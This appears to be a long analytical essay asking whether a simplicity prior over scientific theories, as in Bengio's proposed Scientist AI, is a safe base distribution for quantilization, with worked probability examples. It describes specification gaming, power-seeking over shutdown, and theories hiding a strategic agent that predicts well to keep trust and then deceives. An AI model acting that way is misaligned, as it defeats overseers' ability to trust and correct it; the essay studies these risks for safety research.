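# Is a simplicity prior over scientific theories a safe base distribution for quantilization?

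## Quantilizers, Scientist AI and the kinds of danger at issue

A quantilizer is a rule for making decisions when the objective may be wrong. It scores the options, keeps the best-scoring fraction and picks one at random according to a base distribution, a probability distribution over options set before any scoring. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the rule in a 2016 workshop paper as a safer alternative to maximization. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, an artificial intelligence that would generate theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without goals of its own. It would start from a simplicity prior, a probability distribution over theories that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down.

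Quantilizers and Scientist AI both start from a fixed distribution over options and use a score to shift probability toward the better ones. A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, because if catastrophic options come up often under that distribution, they will still come up after the selection, perhaps more often. Whether a simplicity prior over theories is a safe base distribution depends on how each design works and on what makes a theory a catastrophic option.

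### Why maximizing an imperfect objective goes wrong

People can rarely write down everything they care about, and a system that maximizes a written objective gives no weight to whatever they left out. Taylor's abstract, reprinted in MIRI's announcement *New paper*, gives the example of a program designed to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The announcement also describes a system for curing cancer that lowers cancer rates, as its objective specifies, by raising the rate of some other terminal illness.

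Milder failures of this sort have already happened. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes several. A simulated humanoid rewarded for walking moved in bizarre ways. Other systems earned high reward by exploiting errors in a simulator, with behaviour that would achieve little in the real world. Programs that select social media links to maximize clicks raised clicks, but they also affected people in ways their designers did not intend.

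Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. A written objective is usually a proxy, a measure that correlates with the true aim in ordinary cases. *Another view of quantilizers* gives the example of a paperclip factory. The number of paperclips a factory makes tends to correlate with its usefulness to its owner, but a factory that makes an extremely high number is probably quite bad for that owner. A maximizer chooses such extremes because the proxy is highest there. A more capable maximizer can search more options, so it reaches further beyond the cases in which anyone checked the proxy.

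### How a quantilizer softens the problem

A quantilizer limits this pressure by tying its choice of action to a base distribution. The designer picks that distribution, for instance the actions open to a human, each weighted by how likely a human is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, which is the proxy. It then keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, say the top 1 per cent, and draws one action from that fraction using the original relative weights.

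Suppose a human trader would choose a market-crashing strategy once in a million decisions, and this strategy scores higher than any other. A maximizer chooses it every time. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1 per cent chooses it once in ten thousand decisions, because keeping the top fraction q multiplies an option's probability by at most 1/q, which is 100 here. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, in which the utility function directs the search toward good outcomes, including ones a human would seldom find, and the base distribution keeps the means fairly ordinary.

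Quantilization refines the older idea of satisficing, in which an agent accepts any option whose expected utility is above some threshold. One objection to satisficing is that building a maximizer and handing control to it can be an excellent way to clear the threshold. A quantilizer avoids this problem only if its base distribution makes such delegation rare. The protection therefore comes from the base distribution here too, and MIRI concedes that the method depends strongly on how designers specify that distribution.

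The safe-base requirement is that the expected harm of a draw from the base distribution must be small enough to remain acceptable after selection has multiplied it. A distribution modelled on human actions at least has a track record, since people act all the time and seldom cause catastrophes, but a distribution over all possible theories does not.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that the usual ways of training AI tend to produce agents with goals that nobody specified. Training by reward can lead to the failures just described, and training on human text teaches a system to imitate beings who have goals and sometimes deceive. They propose instead a machine designed to understand the world. Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one in *Introducing LawZero*, his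 announcement of a non-profit organisation to develop the design.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data. Each theory is a set of statements, in ordinary or formal language, that link causes to effects. An inference machine then takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. Bengio and colleagues foresee the system being used as a tool for scientists, as a guardrail that blocks risky actions of other AI systems, and as an aid to research on building more advanced AI safely.

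Four terms from Bayesian statistics describe how the system weighs theories. The prior is a theory's probability before any data, and here it depends on description length, the number of bits needed to write the theory in some chosen language. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, on Bengio's website, assigns a theory of length L a prior proportional to 2 to the power −L. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under the theory. The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the posteriors of all theories sum to one. The posterior predictive is the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by the posterior.

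Suppose there are only three theories about a new drug. Under theory A, the drug harms nobody. Under theory B, it harms half of all patients within a week. Under theory C, it also harms half of all patients, but only after the first week. Theory B takes one bit more to write than A, and C takes one bit more than B, so the priors of A, B and C are in the ratio 4:2:1. Doctors give the drug to three patients, watch them for a week and see no harm. This observation has probability 1 under both A and C. Under B, each patient has a 1/2 chance of showing no harm in that week, so the probability for all three is 1/8.

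| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm within a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harms nobody | 4/7 (57%) | 1 | 16/21 (76%) | 0 |
| B: harms half, within a week | 2/7 (29%) | 1/8 | 1/21 (5%) | 1/2 |
| C: harms half, after a week | 1/7 (14%) | 1 | 4/21 (19%) | 1/2 |

The posterior predictive probability of harm to a fourth patient within a month is 1/21 × 1/2 + 4/21 × 1/2, or about 12 per cent. A system that used only the most probable theory, A, would put the risk at zero. Bengio and colleagues see avoiding such overconfidence as the main safety advantage of the Bayesian approach. When several explanations fit the data and only some predict harm, the Bayesian prediction still assigns harm some probability.

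The world model applies the same principle to single draws. Its proposed sampler is a GFlowNet (generative flow network), a neural network that learns to construct objects with probability proportional to a reward. If the reward is prior times likelihood, the network samples theories from the posterior. In the example, it would sample A in about 16 draws out of 21, C in 4 and B in 1. Proportional sampling therefore includes less probable theories. Over enough draws, it will also produce dangerous theories that a search for the single best one would have missed.

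A working Scientist AI would only approximate the ideal posterior, so a proof about the ideal would not automatically apply to it. Nobody can list every theory, and a network can miss whole regions of good ones, which Bengio and colleagues compare to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Limited computing power also favours theories that take less computation to draw conclusions from, so a chemical rule of thumb can be favoured over the quantum equations behind it. At the time of the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried these sampling methods only on narrow domains with short theories, and the choice of language for measuring a theory's length was still open.

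Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) specify the design further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A trained network, the Predictor, approximates the posterior's answers to questions. It can answer directly or average over a small set of intermediate statements from a second component, the Explainer, much as a proof sketch can raise or lower confidence in a conjecture. The training data distinguish a claim from the fact that someone made it, so that the Predictor estimates what is true rather than merely learning what people write. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of harm too much.

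### When the options are theories

A quantilizer's options are actions, which do harm when the system takes them, but a theory does harm only through its use. A scientist may build something based on it, an operator may rely on its predictions, or a guardrail may use it in deciding to allow an action. An accurate theory of how a virus spreads could help either a vaccine laboratory or someone planning an attack. The catastrophic share of a distribution over theories, meaning the total probability it gives to catastrophic options, therefore depends on how the theories are used as well as on the theories themselves. For the safe-base requirement to have a definite meaning here, a theory must count as catastrophic if drawing it and then using it in the way the deployment allows would lead to catastrophe.

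It also matters whether the system releases single theories or averages over many. A theory with a posterior weight of one in a million can shift an averaged probability by at most about one millionth. If the system instead prints sampled theories for people to read, that theory appears in full about once every million draws.

Bengio and colleagues describe the 2025 design without reference to quantilizers, and there appears to be no published comparison between its prior and a quantilizer's base distribution. The comparison made here is therefore new, and neither design's inventors have endorsed its conclusions. The most similar existing work is by Cohen and colleagues, including Bengio, who study agents that maximize reward under a penalty for straying from a base policy. They call quantilization a closely related approach. Their base policy is a Bayesian imitator of trusted humans with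 a simplicity prior, so two of the ingredients are the same, but its options are actions and not theories. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a related comparison. It proposes building a quantilizer by sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, but concludes that the quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

### Four kinds of dangerous draw

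Some true theories would enable mass harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could exploit Scientist AI to design bioweapons, optimize explosives or develop propaganda for large-scale manipulation. Accuracy does not protect against this, because more data raise the probability of a true theory regardless of how people might use it. Simplicity does not protect against it either, because the laws of physics take very few bits to state. Bengio and colleagues rely on guardrails on questions and answers, security around the system, and law. The 2026 safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse by humans.

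A wrong theory can do damage by understating a harm. Suppose that theory C in the drug example is true. The real risk to a patient is then 50 per cent, but the posterior predictive is 12 per cent, because the simpler theory A fits the same week of observations and outweighs C. A guardrail that passes anything below 15 per cent would let the drug through. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but no one knows which. If that member is in the minority in predicting harm, an equal vote can approve a harmful action. This can happen even though every member is honest and the calculation is correct, because the data do not yet separate the theories. The 2026 argument also excludes harm from such honest, uncoordinated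 errors.

A theory with a hidden agent fits the data but contains a strategic agent whose aims shape its later predictions. Theory A in the drug example makes ordinary mistakes, which can fall anywhere. A theory with a hidden agent would instead predict well for as long as that kept people's trust and go wrong where a false prediction served the agent's aims. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect the simplicity prior to count against such theories, because describing an agent takes extra bits, but they add that the threat needs more research.

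The remaining danger is that the system proposes a harmful plan or experiment on request. The 2025 design includes a separate generator that samples experiments with a probability that rises with the information they would yield about competing theories. Like any proxy, information can favor harmful options. Releasing a pathogen in a city, for example, would be a very informative way to learn how it spreads. The authors therefore want a guardrail over the generator. They also worry that, when the system is asked for plans of action, sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization, and that a goal that is hard to reach within the safety rules might lead the system to loopholes in them. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critique, gives the example of asking how to cure cancer, where the answer could be a series of steps that includes building an AI agent for the job.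 A user could also turn the system itself into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out each answer. In all these cases the options are again actions, so the comparison with a quantilizer applies directly.

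## What a quantilizer requires of its base distribution

Jessica Taylor's definition of a quantilizer uses a base distribution P over actions and a utility function U. We can picture the actions side by side along a line of length 1, in order of expected utility with the best at the left end, each taking up a length equal to its probability under P. The quantilizer picks a random point within distance q of the left end and takes the action at that point.

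Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. If the action lies wholly to the left of the cut, Q(a) equals P(a)/q. If it lies wholly to the right, Q(a) is zero. One action may straddle the cut, and then only the part on the left counts. Here are four actions with q = 0.1:

| Action, best first | Base probability | Length left of the cut | Probability after selection | Ratio |
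|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| D | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from P. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions with nonzero probability under P.

### The bound and its proof

The part of an action to the left of the cut cannot be longer than the whole action, so Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action. The largest ratio of Q(a) to P(a) is the amplification factor, and for a quantilizer it is therefore at most 1/q. Now let c(a) be the cost of action a, and suppose that no cost is below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

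Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of a draw from P. If catastrophic actions cost 1 and all others cost 0, the inequality means that the quantilizer's probability of choosing a catastrophic action is at most the probability of drawing one from P, divided by q.

This proof doesn't depend on the utility function U, so the bound holds even if U is badly wrong or an adversary chose it. But the sign of the costs matters, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

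### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all rules that, for every non-negative cost function, keep the expected cost of the system's choice to at most 1/q times that of a draw from P.

The proof uses the demand to derive a cap on each action's probability. For any action a, consider a cost function that is 1/P(a) for that action and zero for all others. The expected cost is exactly 1 for a draw from P and R(a)/P(a) for a rule that takes a with probability R(a), so the demand holds only if R(a) ≤ P(a)/q. A quantilizer makes the best use of these caps by giving the best action the maximum probability its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

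The theorem fits a designer who trusts P to have a low expected cost but does not know which actions are costly. This designer must allow for the cost falling on the actions where it would do the most damage. Someone who knew that every catastrophic action involved a certain chemical could exclude those actions and maximize over the rest. The theorem also assumes that there is only one decision to make and that an action's true value is U minus a non-negative cost, so the proxy U can overrate an action but never underrate it.

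In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves these results in a slightly more general form and warns about actions that P never takes. If a rule gives any probability to such an action, the rule's possible losses have no limit, because the expected loss under P does not constrain the loss from that action. This problem is hard to avoid when choices are continuous. For example, a smooth distribution over steering wheel angles gives every exact angle probability zero, so a system that settles on the single best angle has no guaranteed limit on its losses. This applies even to a system that maximizes a weighted sum of the proxy and a bonus for resembling human behaviour.

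### Repeated choices

Suppose that one draw in a million from P is catastrophic and that q is one in a thousand. The quantilizer's chance of catastrophe is then at most one in a thousand, and it reaches that figure only if every catastrophic action ranks in the top thousandth. If catastrophic actions were spread evenly across the ranking, the chance would stay at one in a million. Because of Goodhart's law, a designer should still plan for the worst case.

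A risk of one in a thousand may be tolerable once, but it soon adds up:

| Independent decisions | Chance of at least one catastrophe, sampling from P | Same chance for the quantilizer, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99.995% |

To keep the total risk over n decisions below r, the catastrophic share of P must be at most about r × q/n. For a total risk of 1 per cent over a thousand decisions, with q still at one in a thousand, the limit is about one in a hundred million.

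These figures assume that each catastrophe results from a single decision, but some harms come only from a combination of decisions. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings in which Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. For example, a player might twice name a number between 0 and 1 and receive that amount of utility each time, with a uniform base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 that treats the rounds separately names a number above 0.875 both times. The base distribution gives such pairs a total probability of 1/64, so quantilizing each round separately multiplies their probability by 64. A quantilizer that ranks pairs by their sum would choose among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and it would multiply the probability of any pair by at most 8.

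Taylor's more alarming example is an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin flip as its base distribution. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Each choice has a base probability of one half, so quantilizing can at most double its probability. Yet a particular sequence of a million choices could encode a dangerous AI, and that sequence has a probability of 2 to the power −1,000,000 under coin flips. Taylor does not expect a quantilizer that treats each minute separately to produce it, but a designer still cannot assume that the total harm is the sum of the harms from separate decisions. When it is, the total expected harm of repeated quantilization is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

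Applying the quantilizer once, to complete plans, restores the original bound for every kind of cost, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over complete plans. If each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a thousand-step plan has about a one-in-a-thousand chance, and a small q can make the bound useless.

### Choosing q

Selection helps only if the base distribution contains actions that are clearly better than average and not catastrophic, and if q is the right size to select them. Suppose 99 per cent of actions are mediocre, with a proxy score of 1 and no hidden harm. Almost 1 per cent are good, with a score of 10 and no hidden harm. One in a million is extreme, with a score of 100 and a hidden harm of 10,000.

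| q | Chance of an extreme action | Average proxy score | Average score minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 1/2 | 1 in 500,000 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10.01 | 9.01 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10.09 | 0.09 |
| 1/1,000,000 | certain | 100 | −9,900 |

At q = 1/2 the quantilizer keeps too many mediocre actions. As q falls below 1/100, the proxy score barely improves at first, but the hidden harm grows tenfold with each tenfold cut in q. If the only high-scoring actions were the extreme ones, no value of q would help, and the problem would be the proxy.

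A variant of the rule picks among all actions whose score is within a set percentage of the maximum. This avoids mediocre choices, but it is more likely to leave only the extreme actions, as it would here for any margin below 90 per cent. The variant works better if designers provide an easy and harmless way to score close to the maximum. For example, they could ask for a single paperclip, cap the utility at one, and leave steel and simple machinery within reach. If one safe plan gets a nearly perfect score, many similar plans probably do too.

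A designer does not know the values in the last column of the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a safe base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random pick is very likely fine even if nobody can tell whether a particular apple is good. But the paper asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk, since stronger selection seems to improve performance until it fails, possibly all at once. It also notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself, or to make any agent it builds a quantilizer.

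### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

Carey asks what happens when the proxy can underrate actions too. In his setting, an action's true value is its proxy score plus a hidden part. People demonstrate the task, and their demonstrations form the base distribution. The hidden part may be negative, but its average over the demonstrations is at least −k, where k is a known number. The best guarantee then depends on the range of the hidden part:

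| Hidden part of an action's value | Rule with the best guarantee | What the rule guarantees on average |
|---|---|---|
| Never positive (Taylor's case) | Quantilizer | Its proxy score minus k/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Maximizer or imitator | Highest proxy score minus c, or average demonstrated score minus k |
| No limit in either direction | Exact imitator | Average demonstrated score minus k |

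In the middle case, no action can lose more than c, so the best policy is either to maximize the proxy score and accept that loss or to copy the demonstrations. In Taylor's case, a smaller q raises the proxy score but also the possible loss. Lowering q from 1/10 to 1/100 adds 90k to that loss, so this is worthwhile only if the average proxy score rises by more than 90k.

If the hidden value of actions has no upper or lower limit, any departure from the base distribution can be disastrous. Suppose people choose two actions equally often, and one has a hidden value of −1,000,000 and the other +1,000,000. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless, but if the proxy ranks the bad action slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 takes it every time. An upper limit on hidden benefits restores a guarantee, though a weaker one. If hidden benefits are at most 1 and the average hidden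 value is zero, a quantilizer with q = 1/10 can still lose 9, because nine tenths of the actions may gain 1 each while the remaining tenth lose 9 each.

Ordinary human actions may well be two-sided in this way, since small choices can have large, unpredictable effects, both good and bad. A designer can return to Taylor's case by counting only harm, measured against doing nothing. The bound then holds, but the expected harm of an ordinary action may be large, and a quantilizer could keep most of that harm while losing the benefits that had balanced it. The same applies to theories, so a prior whose theories do more good than harm on average may still fail the safe-base requirement.

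Carey also trained quantilizers on human play in three modified computer games, each with a misleading proxy. In a driving game, the proxy rewarded being far to the right, and the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of heading for the finish. In a hopping game, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and the maximizer fell over. In a pinball game, the proxy was the ordinary score, which the maximizer raised by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on the true objective in all three games. However, a quantilizer was substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01. In the other two games, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation.

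Pinball was the only one of the three whose hidden part could not be positive, so theory predicted the best results there. Carey attributes such gaps to the trained system seeing only samples from the base distribution and then only approximating the quantilizer's rule. The experiments compare average scores over a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they provide little evidence about events as rare as one in a million.

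### Random actions and human actions as base distributions

A uniform distribution over actions is easy to write down, and for a physical robot it is mostly harmless, because almost every random sequence of motor commands just makes the robot twitch. But so few sequences make coffee that a coffee-making robot needs a very small q. If one sequence in a trillion succeeds, a quantilizer that succeeds at least half the time needs a q of at most two in a trillion, and its amplification factor can then reach 500 billion.

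If successful actions have total probability b under the base distribution and catastrophic actions have total probability c, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most b/q and causes a catastrophe with probability at most c/q. Lowering q raises both bounds in the same proportion, so a base distribution is good enough for a task only if catastrophes are much rarer under it than successes at that task.

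Uniform sampling works in some simple settings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that sees false rewards in some states of its environment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 states show a reward of at least 0.9, and ten of the 1,000 are corrupt and have a true reward of zero. A maximizer may go straight to a corrupt state and stay there. An agent that picks at random among the 100 high-reward states has an average true reward of at least 0.9 × (1 − 10/100), or 0.81. The guarantee is much weaker if the agent can spend only a small part of its time in high-reward states.

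A uniform base distribution does not remove the incentive to gain power, either. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a result about quantilizers that choose among outcomes with equal base probabilities. For example, a system might have one outcome available if it lets people shut it down and three others if it stays on. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 takes the best of the four. Across all the ways of assigning the same four utilities to these outcomes, staying on is best three times as often as shutdown. The theorem generalizes this count, and similar results hold for maximizers and satisficers. It concerns utility functions rather than the amount of harm, and it is less relevant to the twitching robot, whose random commands give outcomes very unequal probabilities.

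Human actions are a more useful base distribution than random ones. Suppose that people operate the coffee robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. A quantilizer that samples from the best quarter of their attempts can succeed almost always, with an amplification factor of only 4. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that nobody can write down a trusted distribution of human actions explicitly, so it uses a generative model trained on what people do. How well such a model imitates people in unfamiliar situations is a separate problem. Ambitious tasks also bring back the difficulty with random actions. People almost never cure a cancer, so a quantilizer that reliably does so must make a very rare kind of action common, and it could make rare catastrophes more likely by up to the same factor.

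### Short programs as base distributions

A simplicity-weighted base distribution gives a program of L bits a probability of 2 to the power −L. If the program with the highest utility has a probability of at least q, it fills the entire top q fraction of the distribution when programs are ranked by utility. The quantilizer then picks this program with certainty, as a maximizer would. This happens whenever the program's length L is at most log2(1/q), which is about 10 bits for a q of one in a thousand and about 20 bits for one in a million.

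If the best program is longer than log2(1/q) bits, the quantilizer may choose among several programs. It still never does worse, by its own utility function, than the best program of at most log2(1/q) bits. That program has probability at least q under the base distribution, so the top q fraction contains nothing worse.

A critic of quantilizers used this reasoning on an online forum to argue that a quantilizer is in practice a perfect optimizer with a limit on the length of its output. The converse also holds. Let a fixed pseudo-random procedure list strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one in every 1/q of them is in the top fraction q, so a strategy from that fraction very probably appears within the first few multiples of 1/q places. Stating its place in the list takes a few bits more than log2(1/q), plus a constant number of bits for the procedure. An optimizer allowed that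 many bits can therefore reach the quantilizer's threshold. Researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and found this unsatisfactory, so the critic judged quantilizers a failure.

One reader in the discussion accepted the equivalence but applied it to human actions. A quantilizer that keeps the best quarter of them amounts to an imitator of humans whose random seed comes from a superintelligence that can output only two bits. The superintelligence has some influence, but the rest of the action comes from the human model. Another reader asked whether the argument assumed a uniform base distribution. The critic answered that it requires only a distribution under which an n-bit strategy comes up about once in 2^n draws. Random actions could meet this condition without anyone intending it, if some of them consist of typing a short program into another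 computer and then shutting the system off.

The replies weaken the argument against human base distributions but not the argument against a simplicity prior, which by definition gives short descriptions high probability. A short program can also run a long search, so limiting its length does not limit its power. How much this matters depends on the programming language. Switching to a language that adds 20 bits to one program but not to another changes their relative probability by a factor of about a million.

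If a quantilizer over theories has a tolerated risk of r, catastrophic theories must make up at most r × q of the simplicity prior. Each one must therefore be at least log2(1/q) + log2(1/r) bits long, which for q = 1/1,000 and r = 1/1,000,000 is about 30 bits, or four characters of plain text. This minimum length is not sufficient, because many long theories can together exceed the limit. For example, 2 to the power 70 catastrophic theories of 100 bits each would reach it.

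With q at one in a thousand, catastrophic theories need only exceed thirty bits, but the quantilizer would hardly ever find a useful theory of any substantial length. Suppose the only adequate theory takes 1,000 bits. To pick it at least half the time, the quantilizer needs a q of about 2 to the power −999 or less. Keeping the risk of catastrophe to one in a million then requires every catastrophic theory to be at least 1,019 bits long. Safety therefore depends on how much longer the dangerous theories are than the useful ones. The margin must be about 20 bits for this level of risk, and wider if there are many dangerous theories.

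### Other ways of selecting

The proof of the bound uses only the cap on each option's probability, so it extends to any rule R with an amplification factor of K. If R(a) ≤ K × P(a) for every option a, the rule's expected cost is at most K times that of the base distribution, for any non-negative cost. For example, a system that draws k options from P and returns the best has an amplification factor of at most k, because an option can be returned only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most k × P(a).

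*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* relates this factor to the Rényi divergences, a standard family of measures of how far one distribution is from another. The logarithm of K is the Rényi divergence of infinite order. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common penalty in AI training, belongs to the same family, but it averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it does not bound K.

Proportional sampling draws each option with probability proportional to P(a) × s(a), where s(a) is a non-negative score. To make the probabilities add up to one, each product is divided by the average score under P. The ratio of new to old probability is therefore s(a) divided by that average. K is the largest such ratio, the top score divided by the average score, so the designer does not set it in advance.

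K has no fixed upper limit. Suppose there are a million equally likely options, of which one scores a million and the others each score 1. The average score is about 2, so K is about 500,000, and the system chooses the top option half the time. If that option scored a billion, the system would choose it 99.9 per cent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1/10 would choose it with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, however high its score.

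A prompt given to a language model can have an even larger effect. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) suggests treating models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt. If people would write the prompt in one of every trillion texts, the guarantee allows a trillionfold increase in harm. The score here is 1 for texts that contain the prompt and 0 for all others, so the average score is low when the prompt is rare. Bayesian updating selects in the same way, with the prior as the base distribution and the likelihood as the score.

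## How conditioning on data multiplies the weight of a theory

Scientist AI would draw theories from the posterior rather than directly from its simplicity prior. Conditioning on data selects among theories much as a quantilizer selects among actions, and it can multiply a theory's weight by a factor far larger than any 1/q a designer would choose.

### Fit to the data as a utility function

Suppose that every theory is deterministic, so the likelihood is 1 if the theory predicts the data exactly and 0 if it contradicts them. Let F be the set of theories that fit the data, and let q be their total prior probability. Bayes' rule sets the posterior of every theory outside F to zero and divides the prior of every theory in F by q. A quantilizer produces the same distribution if its base distribution is the prior, its utility function gives 1 to theories in F and 0 to the rest, and it keeps the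 top fraction q.

A smaller q would make no difference if tied options share their probability in proportion to their base probabilities, which is how *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines quantilization. All the theories in F tie for first place, so under this definition any q up to the prior mass of F yields the posterior.

The designer of an ordinary quantilizer chooses q, but here it depends on the data. If each observation rules out theories with half of the remaining weight, thirty observations reduce q to about one in a billion.

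Conversely, if a rule has a finite amplification factor, the change it makes to a distribution could be the result of conditioning on some event, possibly one that the original model cannot express. This follows from a theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, which Huttegger (2024) discusses in *Superconditioning*. Under the theorem, a change from one distribution to another could come from such conditioning exactly when some constant B exists such that no option's new probability exceeds B times its old one. For a quantilizer, the event has probability q and occurs when a random point on Taylor's line of actions falls to the left of the cut.

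When theories assign probabilities to the data, updating is proportional sampling with the likelihood as the score. It multiplies each theory's weight by that theory's likelihood divided by the average likelihood under the prior. In the drug example, the average likelihood was 4/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 1/8 + 1/7 × 1 = 3/4, so updating multiplied the weights of theories A and C by 4/3 and the weight of theory B by 1/6.

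### A factor of 2 to the L

The average likelihood is at least the true theory's prior times its likelihood. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this property dominance and derives its main results from it. If the true theory takes L bits, its prior is at least 2^−L, so conditioning can multiply the weight of a theory that fits the data as well as the true one by at most 2^L. The factor comes close to that limit once the data have eliminated nearly everything except the true theory.

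A theory of 1,000 bits is short, about 125 characters of plain text, but 2^1,000 is about 10^301. The table shows how small the catastrophic share of the prior must be to keep the posterior risk below one in a million, if every catastrophic theory fits the data as well as the true one.

| Length of the true theory | Largest possible gain | Catastrophic share needed in the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1,000 | 10^−9 |
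| 30 bits | about 10^9 | 10^−15 |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | 10^−36 |
| 1,000 bits | about 10^301 | 10^−307 |

A catastrophic share of one in a trillion trillion does not ensure safety by itself, because conditioning on data can raise that share almost to certainty if the true theory takes 1,000 bits.

Safety depends on how rare the dangerous theories are relative to the best honest theory, which is the most probable theory that fits the data and also makes sound later predictions. When we divide one theory's posterior by the other's, the average likelihood cancels, leaving their prior odds times the ratio of their likelihoods. If both theories fit the data equally well, the odds depend only on the difference in their lengths. A dangerous theory ten bits longer than the honest one is 1,024 times less probable, whether the honest theory takes 100 bits or 100,000.

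Those odds are for a single dangerous theory. Fifty variants with ten extra bits each have combined odds of 50 to 1,024, or about 5 per cent. A system that printed sampled theories would print a dangerous one about once in every 21 draws. With 1,024 such variants, the dangerous theories together would be as likely as the honest one.

### Counting the variants

Halving a theory's weight for each bit in its description does not automatically give a probability distribution. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so if every string described a theory, each length would contribute a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

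The usual remedy is a prefix-free language, in which no complete description is the beginning of another. If we generate bits by flipping a fair coin, the sequence begins with a particular description of L bits with probability 2 to the power −L. It cannot begin with two different descriptions, because one would then be the beginning of the other. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, which is the Kraft inequality. For example, the descriptions 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1, so no fifth description can be added.

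The inequality limits the total weight of all theories, but not the ratio of the dangerous theories' weight to an honest theory's. An honest theory of 1,000 bits has so little weight that a great many dangerous theories could together outweigh it without exceeding the limit.

A stronger limit applies when the dangerous theories share a form. Suppose each consists of the honest theory's text, ten bits that mark a change, and a prefix-free description of the change. By the Kraft inequality, the weights of all descriptions of the change add up to at most 1. The dangerous theories together then have at most 1/1,024 of the honest theory's weight, however many there are.

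Judging safety by the length of a single variant can therefore be misleading. If 2^90 variants take 100 extra bits each, they have the same total weight as one variant with ten extra bits. Fifty variants with ten extra bits each are equivalent to one with about 4.4. Bits that only settle a detail, such as the date on which the predictions go wrong, cancel out in the sum, so only the bits that every dangerous variant needs reduce the family's total weight.

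The same arithmetic applies to padding. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes that a program of p bits can be extended to a longer length ℓ in 2^(ℓ − p) ways, so its padded copies together weigh as much as the original. An honest theory also benefits from having many equivalent versions. The fair comparison is therefore between the total weight of all honest descriptions and that of all dangerous ones, but nobody has a list of either.

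### Theories that the data cannot separate

According to *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the set of plausible theories tends to shrink exponentially as data accumulate. But if two theories give the past data the same probability, conditioning on that data multiplies their weights by the same factor, so their relative weight still depends only on the prior.

Suppose one theory predicts that a valve will always hold, and another that it will hold for a million cycles and then burst. After 999,999 successful cycles, the odds between them have not changed. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* shows more generally that, after a long run of ones, a Bayesian predictor with a simplicity prior gives a zero at step n a probability of 2 to the power −K(n), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the number of bits needed to describe n. Because round numbers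 have short descriptions, it gives a zero a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093.

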